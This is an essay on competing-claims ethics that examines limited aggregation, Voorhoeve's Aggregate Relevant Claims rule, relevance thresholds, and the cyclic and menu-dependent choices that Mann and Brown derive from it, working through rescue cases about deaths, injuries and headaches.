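# Cyclic and menu-dependent choices in competing-claims ethics, and whether such rules can be optimized

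## Competing claims and how they are compared

Competing-claims ethics deals with choices in which an agent can help some people only by leaving others without help. A health service with a fixed budget faces such choices, and so does a rescuer who can reach only one of two shipwrecks. A person has a *claim* on the agent when she would be better off under one available option than under another. The *strength* of her claim is how much she stands to gain, with extra weight if she is badly off.

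Many philosophers who write about these choices want to compare people's claims in pairs, and to let many weaker claims together outweigh a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. This fits widely shared judgements about who should get help. But when there are three or more options, the rule can rank them in a circle, and adding or removing an option that nobody would pick can change the choice. Both problems bear on whether an agent could optimize by such a rule, and on whether other people could exploit an agent that tried.

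### Two choices and three answers

Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, illustrates the basic conflict with two cases. In Life for Headaches, the agent can save one person from a premature death or spare some number of people a mild headache. It seems that the agent ought to save the life however many headaches there are. In Legs for Arms, the agent can save one person from losing her legs or save some number of people from losing an arm each. Here the number does seem to matter, since the agent should save the legs rather than two or three arms, but should save the arms if there are enough of them.

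One way to respond is to sum the claims on each side and help the side with the larger total in both cases. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls this Pure Aggregation; it is also called full aggregation. Utilitarianism, which adds up well-being and gives nobody extra weight, is the best-known version, but theories that give the badly off some finite extra weight belong here too. The extra weight only raises the number of smaller claims needed to outweigh a larger one. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) calculate this number for an ailment so mild that each year with it is as bad as losing a thousandth of a year in good health. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, it takes a thousand cases, each lasting from age twenty to eighty, to outweigh the death of one twenty-year-old. Under the weights that a Norwegian priority-setting committee proposed, it takes three thousand.

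In 1990, officials setting Oregon's priorities for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, recommended on grounds of cost-effectiveness that tooth capping take precedence over treatment for otherwise fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, takes the outrage as support for limits on adding up smaller claims to outweigh larger ones. The philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes it to simple compassion for the people whom the policy would let die. The episode alone can't settle which of them is right.

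The opposite rule, which Tomlin calls Anti-Aggregation, is to always satisfy the strongest claim, no matter how many weaker ones compete with it. This seems right when the weaker claims concern headaches but wrong when they concern arms, since the agent would have to save one person's legs rather than a million arms. The rule's appeal comes from its method of comparing claims individually. In his 1979 essay "Equality", Thomas Nagel suggested that respect for the separateness of persons requires the agent to compare each person's claim separately with each competing claim. T. M. Scanlon built a similar restriction into his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He allows people to object to a principle only on behalf of an individual, not on behalf of a group's combined claims.

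Van Gils (2019) argues in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* that this restriction rules out a great deal. Suppose the agent can save either one stranger or two others from death. Compared one by one, all three claims are equal, and neither of the two may point out that saving her would also save someone else. Under this method the agent would toss a coin, but almost everyone, including Scanlon, thinks the agent should save the two.

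Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep the attractive part of each answer. The agent may add up weaker claims against a stronger one, but only if the weaker claims are "relevant" to it, meaning close enough in strength. In the earlier examples, the claims involving arms are relevant to the claims involving legs, but the headaches are not relevant to the life. Scanlon introduced this use of "relevant", and Frances Kamm defends a similar principle on which some losses are too small to affect a decision when much more is at stake for someone else.

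Support for limited aggregation differs between the groups surveyed. In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9 per cent of 532 respondents, most of them philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, said that some number of cases of paraplegia should take priority over one young adult's life but that no number of headaches should. Among 389 people from a broader UK sample, Luptakova and Voorhoeve found that limited aggregation was the most popular of the philosophers' theories, but it fit the answers of at most 33 per cent. Full aggregation fit 12 per cent, and always putting lives first fit another 12 per cent. A further 44 per cent fit none of these theories, often because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of a fatal illness and curing 100 of paraplegia.

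### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The version that most of the later debate takes as its target comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. He calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to the agent's help. Someone for whom nothing is at stake has none.
2. Two claims compete just in case the agent cannot satisfy both.
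3. A claim is stronger the more the person's well-being would rise with help, and stronger the lower the level from which it would rise.
4. A claim counts as relevant just when it is sufficiently strong next to the strongest competing claim.
5. The agent should choose an option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, with each claim weighted by its strength.

Most of this is ordinary. Without the fourth clause, ARC would be full aggregation with some priority for the badly off.

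Voorhoeve discusses the rule only for simple cases. In these cases, the agent knows what each option will bring, and the harms have natural causes. Each option gives each person either the best or the worst outcome she could have. The claims to any one option are either all relevant or all irrelevant.

Tomlin objects that real groups are mixed, which makes the fourth clause ambiguous. Suppose some people in one group face death and others face a mild impairment, while everyone in the other group faces a severe impairment. One could measure the mild impairments against the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, which is a death in their own group, and they might then not count. Or one could measure them against the strongest claim they compete with, a severe impairment, and they might then count. Mann adopts the second reading. The two readings agree when everyone in a group has the same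 stake, so the examples below use only such groups.

### Why some claims should not count

Voorhoeve defends this kind of cut-off using Nagel's contrast. If everyone's well-being has equal value, a hundred claims of a given strength matter a hundred times as much as one, so the agent should satisfy the greatest sum of claims. But the agent should satisfy the strongest claim if the separateness of persons requires comparing claims one by one, since that claim wins every comparison. Voorhoeve thinks both demands are legitimate. Under ARC, the agent follows the first as long as this does not depart too far from the second.

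To decide whether a claim is too weak to be relevant, he imagines that the person who has it must alone choose between her claim and the strongest competing one, which belongs to a stranger. She has as much concern for herself as morality permits and only as much altruism as it requires. If she would be permitted to put her own claim first, others can sympathize with her wish to press it, so it is relevant; otherwise it is irrelevant.

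Voorhoeve argues that a person who could use her own resources either to prevent her own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's terminal illness may look after herself. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but it would go beyond duty. She may not, however, let the stranger die to avoid a headache. So paraplegia is relevant to death and a headache isn't. If an agent takes up each person's point of view in the headache case, she finds that saving the life has priority from all of them, so nobody has a remaining complaint. For this reason, Voorhoeve holds that it would be especially bad to let a large number of headaches outweigh a death.

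John Halstead objects that one could combine the two approaches in endlessly many ways, and that the only reason to favour this combination is the wish to get the right answers about lives and headaches. Voorhoeve replies that judgements about cases may support a principle, and that his principle also draws on a distinction already present in one-by-one comparison, between claims a person may press and claims she may not. This seems a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it will not persuade anyone who sees no merit in comparing claims one by one. Voorhoeve concedes this. He assumes the merits of that approach and asks which departures from it are the worst.

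Campbell Brown (2022) raises a different difficulty in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*. Let *k* be the largest factor by which a person may multiply her own stake when she weighs it against a stranger's. She may put her own claim of strength *s* ahead of the stranger's claim of strength *S* just when *k* × *s* is at least *S*, or equivalently when *s*/*S* is at least 1/*k*. The more selfishness morality permits, the larger *k* is, and the weaker a claim can be and still count. On this model, a moral view that is more lenient about self-interest must also be more favorable to aggregation. Brown calls this link spurious. It is hard to see why someone's views about what a person owes to strangers should settle how a public official aggregates other people's claims. But the objection concerns the source of the threshold, so a defender of limited aggregation could drop Voorhoeve's derivation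 and keep a threshold.

### Relevance as a ratio

"Sufficiently strong" is not yet a test that anyone can apply. The simplest way to make it one is to fix a *relevance threshold*, written ρ (rho): the smallest ratio of a weaker claim's strength to a stronger one's at which the weaker still counts against the stronger. A claim of strength *s* is then relevant to a competing claim of strength *S* if

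*s* / *S* ≥ ρ.

In the model from the last paragraph, the threshold ρ is 1/*k*. The two simpler theories correspond to the extreme values of ρ. At ρ = 0, every claim is relevant, and the rule is full aggregation. At ρ = 1, only claims at least as strong as their strongest competitor count, so the rule satisfies the strongest claim, and numbers matter only when the strongest claims on the two sides are equal. Limited aggregation covers the values in between.

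The test requires a common scale for different people's stakes, on which zero means that nothing is at stake. Van Gils makes a similar assumption when he treats different kinds of harm as commensurate, and a critic could dispute this. There are also other ways to make the idea precise. Scanlon speaks of broad categories of moral seriousness, though van Gils complains that he never explains them. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight might decrease gradually as the gap widens, and reach zero only at the threshold. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, surveys a range of formal versions and finds problems with several. A single ratio is enough to show the structure that causes the difficulty when there are three options.

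For that purpose, Mann adds a middle option to Life for Headaches. She gives the number of people in each group but not the strengths of their claims, so the strengths below are illustrative.

| Option | What the agent does | People | Strength of each claim | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | saves from death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | saves from serious injury | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| C | saves from headaches | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

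Let ρ be 0.005, so that a claim counts against another if it is at least one two-hundredth as strong. Each pair then gives one ratio to check:

- Serious injury against death: 10/100 = 0.1. This is above 0.005, so the injuries are relevant to the death.
- Headache against serious injury: 0.1/10 = 0.01. This is also above 0.005, so the headaches are relevant to the injuries.
- Headache against death: 0.1/100 = 0.001. This falls short, so the headaches are irrelevant to the death.

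A stronger claim is always relevant to a weaker one, so that direction needs no check. Any value of ρ above 0.001 and no higher than 0.01 sorts the claims in the same way. The figures also fit Mann's case, in which she stipulates that 100 serious injuries outweigh one death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh one serious injury.

The strengths are chosen to keep the arithmetic short and are not meant as estimates. They make a death only a thousand times as bad as a headache, which is far too low.

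### Comparing claims and comparing levels

ARC, Nagel's one-by-one method and Scanlon's contractualism all depend on what each person stands to gain or lose as the agent moves from one option to another. *Leximin*, a rule with a similar concern for those at the bottom, depends only on how badly off people end up. Under leximin, the agent makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then breaks ties by doing the same for the second worst-off, and so on.

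Suppose an agent can help only one of two people. Help would raise the first from level 10 to 11 and the second from 20 to 90. Leximin favours the first person, because the worst-off person would then be at 11 rather than 10. A rule that compares claims will favour the second, who stands to gain 70 points rather than 1, unless it gives a point at the bottom more than seventy times the weight of a point higher up. The two approaches are easy to confuse. According to Voorhoeve, Nagel writes in some passages as if comparing claims one by one meant giving priority to whoever is worst off, but recognizes in others that it does not.

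In Mann's example, leximin is as strict as the rule of the strongest claim. The person who dies ends up worse off than anyone else, so leximin picks A whenever A is available, and it picks B over C. Leximin uses only a list of final levels for each option, sorted from worst to best, and the list for A doesn't depend on what else the agent could do. The strength of a person's claim to an option, by contrast, depends on how she would fare under some alternative, so there are no claims to compare until the agent is considering at least two options.

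### Menus and choice functions

Three terms from the theory of choice help describe what a rule recommends as the available options vary. A *menu* is the set of available options. An agent who can do A or B, but not C, faces the menu {A, B}. A *choice function* is a rule that specifies, for every menu, which options the agent may choose. It always permits at least one and may permit several, for instance when two options tie. A *pairwise verdict* is what the rule recommends from a menu of two options. "B over A" means that the agent should choose B from {A, B}. This verdict is about what to do, and it does not settle whether B would also bring about a better state of the world. Tomlin stresses the difference because Larry Temkin defends a form of limited aggregation about which outcomes are better, whereas Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve are concerned with whom to save.

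Three options give four menus with more than one option: {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. If a rule ranks the options from best to worst, as leximin does, the choices from the three pairs determine the choice from the full menu, because the agent always takes the highest-ranked option available. A choice function need not have this property. In Mann's example, ARC requires the agent to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each option loses to another, so the pairwise choices do not determine which option ARC requires from the full menu.

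## How pairwise comparison produces cycles

### The three verdicts

Mann does not put a number on the relevance threshold in her example. With the illustrative strengths and an illustrative threshold of 0.005, the three pairs come out under ARC as follows:

- A or B: The injuries count against the death. They sum to 1,000 against 100, so the agent should choose B.
- B or C: The headaches count against the injuries. They sum to 100,000 against 1,000, so the agent should choose C.
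- A or C: The headaches do not count against the death. The agent weighs 100 against nothing and should choose A.

These verdicts form a *cycle*: B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The arithmetic is correct, and the sums alone would rank C first, B second and A last. The table below gives the margin by which the first-named option wins under full aggregation, which counts every claim, and under ARC. A minus sign means that it loses.

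| Verdict | Margin under full aggregation | Margin under ARC |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 900 | 900 |
| C over B | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| A over C | −99,900 | 100 |

Under full aggregation, the margins around the circle add up to zero, because each margin is the difference between two fixed totals, and each total is added once and subtracted once. Three numbers that add up to zero cannot all be positive, so full aggregation cannot produce a cycle here. Under ARC, the agent credits C with 100,000 when the alternative is B and with nothing when the alternative is A. Because an option's total can now depend on the alternative, the margins need not add up to zero.

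Norcross's *Contractualism and Aggregation* (2002) and Parfit's *Justifiability to each person* (2003) discussed cases with this structure more than a decade before Voorhoeve published ARC, his version of the view.

### Why "close enough" does not carry over

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z*, it also holds between *x* and *z*. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives within a mile of" is not, because Ann can live within a mile of Bob, and Bob within a mile of Carol, while Ann and Carol live more than a mile apart.

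Relevance, like living within a mile of someone, is not transitive. In Mann's example, the headaches are close enough to the injuries, and the injuries are close enough to the death, but the headaches are not close enough to the death. A threshold of 0.005 permits a factor of up to 200. The injuries and the death differ by a factor of 10, and the headaches and the injuries by a factor of 100, but these gaps multiply, so the headaches and the death differ by a factor of 1,000. The analogy is exact on a logarithmic scale, which turns ratios into distances. In powers of ten, the threshold allows a distance of about 2.3 units. The injury is one unit below the death and the headache is two units below the injury, so the headache is three units below the death.

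Liao and Lim call current versions of limited aggregation "Comparative Approaches" because they assess the relative strengths of claims. Under full aggregation, an agent can also compare options by weighing the gains and losses between them, and this does not produce cycles. Cycles can arise when the comparison also determines which claims she may weigh.

The cycle doesn't depend on ARC's sudden cut-off, which gives a claim just above the threshold its full weight and a claim just below it none. Alec Walen's gradually declining weights remove that jump but not the cycle, because as long as claims above the threshold have some weight, enough of them can outweigh a stronger claim. Suppose the weight declines in a straight line, from full weight for a claim as strong as its strongest competitor to none at a ratio of 0.005. Against a death, each injury then keeps about 9.5 per cent of its weight,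 so 100 injuries come to about 95 and no longer outweigh the death, but 200 come to about 191 and do. Against an injury, each headache keeps about half a per cent of its weight, so it takes around four million headaches to outweigh 200 injuries. With five million headaches in C, the agent should again choose B over A, C over B and A over C. Mann also holds that her arguments apply equally to Walen's model.

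### A cycle for every threshold

Campbell Brown shows in *Is close enough good enough?* that a cycle can be constructed for any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. A defender of limited aggregation therefore cannot avoid cycles by replacing 0.005 with another figure in that range.

In a simple example, option A has one person with a claim of strength 1, option B has *n* people with claims of strength ρ, and option C has *m* people with claims of strength ρ², where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The groups are large enough that *n*ρ exceeds 1 and *m*ρ² exceeds *n*ρ. Each claim in B is exactly ρ times as strong as the claim in A, which is just enough for it to count, so B defeats A because its claims have the greater total strength. C defeats B for the same reason. But each claim in C is only ρ² times as strong as the claim in A. Since ρ² is smaller than ρ, none of the claims in C count against A, and A defeats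 C.

The construction breaks down at the two extremes. If ρ is 1, all three strengths are the same and every claim counts. If ρ is 0, there is nothing at stake for anyone in B or C. Between them, these are the smallest groups that the recipe allows when the single claim in A has a strength of 100:

| Threshold ρ | Strength of each claim in A, B and C | People in A, B and C | Sums in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
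| 0.9 | 100; 90; 81 | 1; 2; 3 | 100; 180; 243 |
| 0.5 | 100; 50; 25 | 1; 3; 7 | 100; 150; 175 |
| 0.1 | 100; 10; 1 | 1; 11; 111 | 100; 110; 111 |
| 0.005 | 100; 0.5; 0.0025 | 1; 201; 40,201 | 100; 100.5; 100.5025 |

With a strict threshold of 0.9, six people are enough to produce a cycle, and the weakest claim is about four-fifths as strong as the strongest. The problem therefore remains even if people cannot imagine a million headaches and their judgements about such numbers are worthless. A more lenient threshold requires larger groups and a wider spread of harms.

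The recipe leaves the choice of harms open, but a critic may want a cycle between two particular harms, such as a death and a headache. A single middle option cannot always connect them. Let *S* and *s* be the strengths of the greater and lesser claims. The middle claims must be at least ρ*S* to count against the greater claim, and at most *s*/ρ for the lesser claims to count against the middle claims. Both conditions can hold only if *s* is at least ρ²*S*. With a threshold of ρ = 0.005, a headache would have to be at least one forty-thousandth as strong as a death. The illustrative figures meet this condition, but a headache might well be weaker.

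Mann anticipates gaps of this kind and points out that one can close them by adding further options. Suppose that a headache is only a millionth as strong as a death. Four options are then enough:

| Option | People | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| C | 40,000 | 0.01 | 400 |
| D | 8,000,000 | 0.0001 | 800 |

The claims in each option are a hundredth as strong as those in the option above, so the agent should choose B over A, C over B and D over C. The headaches in D do not count against the death in A, so she should choose A over D. A, B and C also form a cycle, because the claims in C are too weak to count against the claim in A. This corresponds to Mann's other remedy, which is to keep three options and strengthen the weakest claims.

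### A cycle in which nobody's claims are added up

In every case so far, some verdicts depend on the number of people with weaker claims. It is natural to conclude that the culprit is aggregation, and that an agent who compared claims strictly one by one would be safe. Brown has a second cycle that tells against this. It involves three people, whose levels of well-being rotate from option to option:

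| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| *b* | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| *c* | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The strength of a person's claim here is the difference between her levels in the two options. To give extra weight to the badly off, one can treat the figures as already adjusted. Mann, following Brown, describes using a function that rises more slowly at higher levels to convert each person's well-being into a weighted level. The strength of her claim is then the difference between her weighted levels in the two options.

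Let ρ be 0.6, and suppose the agent must choose between *a* and *c*. Person 1 would be at 1 under *a* and at 2 under *c*, so she has a claim of strength 1 to *c*. The other two would each be 0.5 worse off under *c*, so each has a claim of strength 0.5 to *a*. Their claims are half as strong as hers, which is below the threshold, so they don't count, and *c* defeats *a*.

In a choice between *c* and *b*, person 2 has the claim of strength 1, because she would rise from 1 to 2 under *b*. The others would again lose 0.5 each, so *b* defeats *c*. Between *b* and *a*, person 3 would rise from 1 to 2 under *a*, so *a* defeats *b*. This completes the cycle, even though a single claim decided each comparison and the agent never added one person's claim to another's.

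Each step moves the person at the bottom to the top and each of the others down one place. After three steps everyone is back at their original level, having gained 1 once and lost 0.5 twice. At each step the agent counted the gain but not the losses. With a threshold of 0.5 or lower, she would have counted both, and each comparison would have been a tie between a gain of 1 and two losses of 0.5. Full aggregation also gives a tie, because the levels in every option add up to 4.5.

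In Brown's case, a rule that considers only the strongest claim produces the same cycle as ARC. Person 1 has the strongest claim when the agent compares *c* with *a*, person 2 when she compares *b* with *c*, and person 3 when she compares *a* with *b*. So replacing limited aggregation with Nagel's one-by-one method doesn't always eliminate cycles. It does in Mann's case, where an agent who always satisfies the strongest claim ranks A above B and B above C. Each person in that case either gets help or doesn't, so the strength of her claim is the same whichever alternative the agent considers, and each option has a fixed strongest claim. In Brown's case, each person has three possible levels, so the strength of a claim can depend on the alternative. Person 1's claim to *c*, for example, has a strength of 1 against *a* but only 0.5 against *b*.

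Leximin avoids this cycle because it compares only the options' sorted lists of levels, ignoring which person is at which level. Here all three options have the same list (1, 1.5, 2), so leximin is indifferent between them, and the agent may choose any of the three from any menu that contains it.

As it stands, the example works for thresholds above 0.5, but adding people extends it to lower ones. Suppose *n* people occupy levels 1 to *n*, and each step again moves the lowest person to the top and everyone else down by one. The person who rises gains *n* − 1, and each of the others loses 1. Their claims do not count if 1/(*n* − 1) is less than ρ, which is true for any ρ above zero if *n* is large enough. Four people are enough for a threshold of 0.4, while a threshold of 0.005 requires 202 people and a cycle of 202 options.

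A defender of ARC can correctly reply that the example lies outside its official scope, since Voorhoeve sets aside cases in which a person could end up at more than two levels. But this is a weak defence, because real policies often leave people somewhere between their best and worst prospects, and Mann thinks it would be a shortcoming of the view if it had no answer in such cases.

### What may the agent choose from all three?

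A cycle need not trouble an agent who only ever faces two options at a time, because she knows what to do in each case. She saves the people with injuries rather than the life, cures the headaches rather than the injuries, and saves the life rather than curing the headaches. The difficulty comes when A, B and C are all available. According to Mann, each option then seems to be ruled out by the one that defeats it, so it is hard to see how the agent could permissibly choose any of them.

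That reasoning assumes that an option which is wrong in a choice between two is still wrong when there is a third. This assumption follows from *contraction consistency*, which the economist Amartya Sen called condition alpha. Under this principle, if the agent may choose an option from a menu, she may still choose it after other options are removed. For example, the fastest runner in a school is also the fastest runner in her own class. Equivalently, an option the agent may not choose from a small menu doesn't become permissible when more options are added.

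To prove that cycles conflict with this principle, suppose that the agent may choose only B from {A, B}, only C from {B, C} and only A from {A, C}. Now consider the menu {A, B, C}.

1. If she may choose A from it, then by contraction consistency she may choose A from {A, B}. But she may choose only B from that pair.
2. If she may choose B from it, then she may choose B from {B, C}. But she may choose only C from that pair.
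3. If she may choose C from it, then she may choose C from {A, C}. But she may choose only A from that pair.

So any rule with these verdicts must either permit nothing from {A, B, C} or violate contraction consistency. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, since each option in it loses to another option on the menu.

The proof doesn't rely on claims, thresholds or well-being, or assume that the options can be ranked from best to worst. It requires a strict verdict on each pair, so a single tie can make it fail. If the agent were permitted to choose either A or C from {A, C}, she could choose C from all three options without violating the principle, because she could also choose C from each pair that contains it. But then she would be permitted to cure headaches and let someone die, which limited aggregation is supposed to forbid.

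Brown gives names to the commitments that come into conflict. In rough terms, they are these:

- *Moderate Non-Aggregation*: some harms are so much smaller than others that no number of the smaller ones can outweigh one of the greater.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: there is no sharp line on the scale of harms such that harms just below it can never outweigh a harm just above it, however many there are.
- *No Obligation Cycles*: what the agent ought to choose from pairs of options never goes round in a circle.
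- *No Prohibition Dilemmas*: in every choice, the agent may choose at least one option.

Moderate Non-Aggregation and Non-Arbitrariness can together produce a cycle, even without a fixed ratio. An agent might have to choose between preventing one death and sparing many people a slightly smaller harm. If there is no sharp line, the agent is obliged to help the larger group when it has enough people. The same reasoning applies to a choice between that group and many more people who each face a slightly smaller harm, and so on. If finitely many such steps lead from deaths to headaches, the series ends with an enormous number of headaches, and each group in it outweighs the one before. But by Moderate Non-Aggregation, the headaches can't outweigh the original death, so the obligations form a cycle, contrary to No Obligation Cycles.

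An opponent of cycles could give up Non-Arbitrariness and draw a line at some strength of claim. Suppose the line is at 10. Then a million people who each stand to lose 9.99 could not outweigh one person who stands to lose 10, although no one would notice the difference between their losses. Mann considers a view of this sort, which divides claims into an inferior and a superior category. She allows that it might avoid cycles but doubts that it would still be a version of limited aggregation. Her doubt seems justified, because limited aggregation was attractive for letting claims of similar strength be weighed against each other, and the line prevents this for claims just above and below it.

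If the cycle stays, the agent's choice from {A, B, C} must break either No Prohibition Dilemmas or contraction consistency. Brown reports that Parfit concludes that every option would be wrong, which follows if contraction consistency holds. Some philosophers accept that there are moral dilemmas in which an agent can't avoid acting wrongly, for instance when she has made two promises and can keep only one. But the rescuer in Mann's case has merely come upon three groups of people who need help. She has made no promises and did nothing to cause her predicament.

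The verdict that every option is wrong is also useless to her. If she has a fourth option of helping nobody, it loses to each of the others, since the people she could have helped would have claims and nobody would have a claim on the other side. But if every option is wrong, then saving 100 people from serious injury is wrong, and so is walking away. Walking away is surely more seriously wrong, but that does not tell her which of the three groups to help, because the pairwise verdicts among A, B and C still form a cycle.

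For these reasons, most defenders of limited aggregation will want to keep No Prohibition Dilemmas. If they also keep the cycle, the proof shows that they must let the agent choose, from all three options, one that would be forbidden if one of the others were missing. Voorhoeve accepts this consequence. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing this way is irrational, but it at least allows the agent to help someone.

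## Letting the whole menu decide which claims count

The fourth clause of ARC compares each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it. When there are only two options, this is the strongest claim to the other option. Voorhoeve extends the clause to larger menus. As Mann formulates this extension, a claim to an option counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim to any other option on the menu. The rest of ARC stays the same.

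This approach is *menu-wide relevance*, which Mann calls "global relevance". Each claim counts against all the other options or against none. On the rival view, *pairwise relevance* (Mann's "binary relevance"), headaches can count against injuries but not against a death, even when all three are at stake in the same choice.

In Mann's three-option case (one death, 100 serious injuries or a million headaches), the illustrative strengths and threshold used so far give these totals:

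| Menu | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 100 | 1,000 | – | B |
| {B, C} | – | 1,000 | 100,000 | C |
| {A, C} | 100 | – | 0 | A |
| {A, B, C} | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | B |

Only C's total depends on the menu, dropping from 100,000 to zero whenever A is available. So the agent should choose B from all three options, but C from {B, C}.

This rule always gives an answer. The strongest claim on a menu always counts, so at least one option has a total above zero. Each option has only one total on a given menu, so the totals can't form a cycle. The cycle appears only when one compares verdicts from different menus. The agent also never cures headaches when she could save a life instead. Mann agrees that B seems to be the right choice from {A, B, C}.

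### Respect for the person with most at stake

Awkwardly, A affects the choice between B and C even though the agent does not choose A. In Voorhoeve's own example, an agent can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia, or a billion from losing a finger. He assumes that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. She should prevent the paraplegias if all three options are available, but save the fingers if she can't prevent the death.

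Norcross, Parfit and Halstead all think this pattern counts decisively against ARC. Suppose the agent knows she can help either of the two larger groups, but doesn't know whether she could save the dying person instead. Under ARC, she should make some effort to find out, because the answer determines which group she should help. But she already knows she won't save him, so she seems to have no reason to investigate whether she could.

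They also doubt that the pattern fits ARC's rationale. Suppose the agent was about to save the fingers when she learned that she could save the dying person. Out of respect for what he has at stake, she now prevents the paraplegias instead. He dies either way, and it is hard to see how respect for him could require her to help one group of strangers rather than another.

Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way, and adapts a case from Frances Kamm to show this. A woman with a spare room could take in an asylum seeker. This would disrupt her life, so it is more than morality requires, and she decides to keep living alone. Then an acquaintance she once promised to host asks to stay for a few months. It would be wrong to break the promise just to protect her privacy, but she may break it to take in an asylum seeker. Since she must give up her privacy either way, she would rather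 do the greater good, so she takes in the asylum seeker.

The acquaintance's request changes what she may do, even though she turns it down. If she couldn't remember whether he had asked, she should look for his email, despite knowing that she would refuse. She respects the promise by not living alone, which it rules out. According to Voorhoeve, the dying person's claim works like the promise. Saving fingers rather than his life would be disrespectful to him, but preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia instead of saving him would not.

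I think this is a good answer to the charge that the pattern is bizarre. An option that an agent rejects can change which of the remaining options she may take, so she can have reason to find out whether it is available. But the analogy leaves open how far the effect extends. The promise prevents the woman's wish for privacy from justifying turning the acquaintance away, but her privacy may still have weight in her other decisions.

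### Mann's counterexample

Mann exploits this gap with a case in which one option helps two kinds of people:

- A: save one person from death.
- B: save 1,000 people from serious injury.
- C: save 999 people from serious injury and 1,000,000 people from headaches.

Suppose that B and C help different people, and that the claims have the same strengths as before. Between A and B, the injuries sum to 10,000 against 100 for the death, so B wins. Between A and C, the headaches don't count, but the 999 injuries sum to 9,990 against 100, so C wins. Between B and C, every claim counts, and C wins with 109,990 against 10,000.

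C defeats both alternatives one-on-one, so there is no cycle, and an agent who chose C could justify her choice against each of them. But with all three options on the menu, the death makes the headaches irrelevant to every comparison. The totals are then 100 for A, 10,000 for B and 9,990 for C, so the agent must choose B. B wins by a single injury, and it would still win if C cured a billion headaches rather than a million. If A became unavailable, she would have to switch to C, which would win by 99,990.

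Mann thinks people would naturally reason about this case differently. Even without considering the headaches, A is clearly not the option to choose, because B and C each prevent enough serious injuries to outweigh one death. The agent then only has to choose between B and C, and the headaches do seem to matter to that choice.

A defender of menu-wide relevance can appeal to respect again. In Voorhoeve's original argument, an agent who does not save the dying person must at least not satisfy irrelevant claims instead. This doesn't suit C, because C satisfies both relevant and irrelevant claims. Mann therefore restates the requirement in terms of weight. Perhaps the agent respects the dying person by giving irrelevant claims no weight in her decision. She would then have to ignore the headaches and choose B.

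Mann answers that respect could just as well require only that the agent give the headaches no weight *against the dying person's claim*. An agent who rejects A because of the injuries, and considers the headaches only when comparing B with C, meets this requirement because she never counts a headache as a reason for leaving someone to die.

Voorhoeve's analogy seems to support Mann here. Suppose two asylum seekers need a room, and one would disturb the woman slightly less than the other. Her wish for peace and quiet was not a good enough reason to break her promise, but once she has a good enough reason, she may surely consider that wish when choosing which of them to take in. It would be strange to say that respect for her acquaintance forbids this.

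Under the weaker requirement, however, an agent who counts headaches against injuries but not against a death still faces the cycle in the original case, where C cures only headaches. Menu-wide relevance settles what this agent should choose. Mann needs a further rule to do so, and she adds one.

In Mann's view, a more generous test of relevance would not save the menu-wide approach, because the trouble comes from giving each claim a single status for the whole menu, when the headaches should count against B and not against A. She is right about the reasoning, but a single status could still yield the verdicts she wants in these two cases. Suppose that an otherwise irrelevant claim counts if its option would defeat the option with the much stronger claim even without that claim. The headaches then count when they come with 999 prevented injuries, and C wins, but they don't count when they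 come alone, so B still wins in the original case. However, this amendment gives up much of what made the approach menu-wide, since it needs a pairwise contest between A and C to settle whether a headache counts. It also does nothing about Mann's second objection.

### Expansion consistency and the Pareto rule

Campbell Brown, who calls Voorhoeve's extension the "global approach", states a general condition that it violates, *expansion consistency*. If an agent may choose one option from a menu, and a second option on that menu is at least as choiceworthy when the two are compared on their own, then she may also choose the second. Brown favours a different rule for cycles partly because it satisfies this condition. Menu-wide relevance violates the condition in both of Mann's cases, because the agent must choose B from {A, B, C} even though C defeats B.

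A defender of limited aggregation can accept this result in the original case. If a rule satisfies expansion consistency and permits one option in a cycle, it must also permit the option that defeats it, and so on around the cycle. The rule would therefore permit the agent to cure the headaches and let someone die. Anyone who wants to forbid this must reject expansion consistency for cycles. But this defence isn't available in the case with 999 injuries, which has no cycle. There, expansion consistency would require only that the agent be allowed to choose an option that defeats every alternative.

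As Mann notes, Brown also raises the possibility of combining the menu-wide approach with a Pareto rule, which excludes an option if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. A variant of Mann's case shows why the approach needs such a rule. Suppose that B and C save *the same* 1,000 people from serious injury, and that C also cures a million headaches. When A is on the menu, the headaches don't count and B and C tie at 10,000. The approach would then permit the agent to leave a million headaches uncured for no reason. The Pareto rule prevents this by excluding B.

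But the repair fails if C saves only 999 of those 1,000 people. One person is then better off under B, so the Pareto rule no longer excludes B, and menu-wide relevance requires the agent to choose it. She leaves a million people with headaches to spare one person a serious injury, although a thousand headaches would be enough to outweigh that injury. She must do this because the menu also includes an option to prevent a death, even though she does not choose that option.

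### Which claim does an option satisfy?

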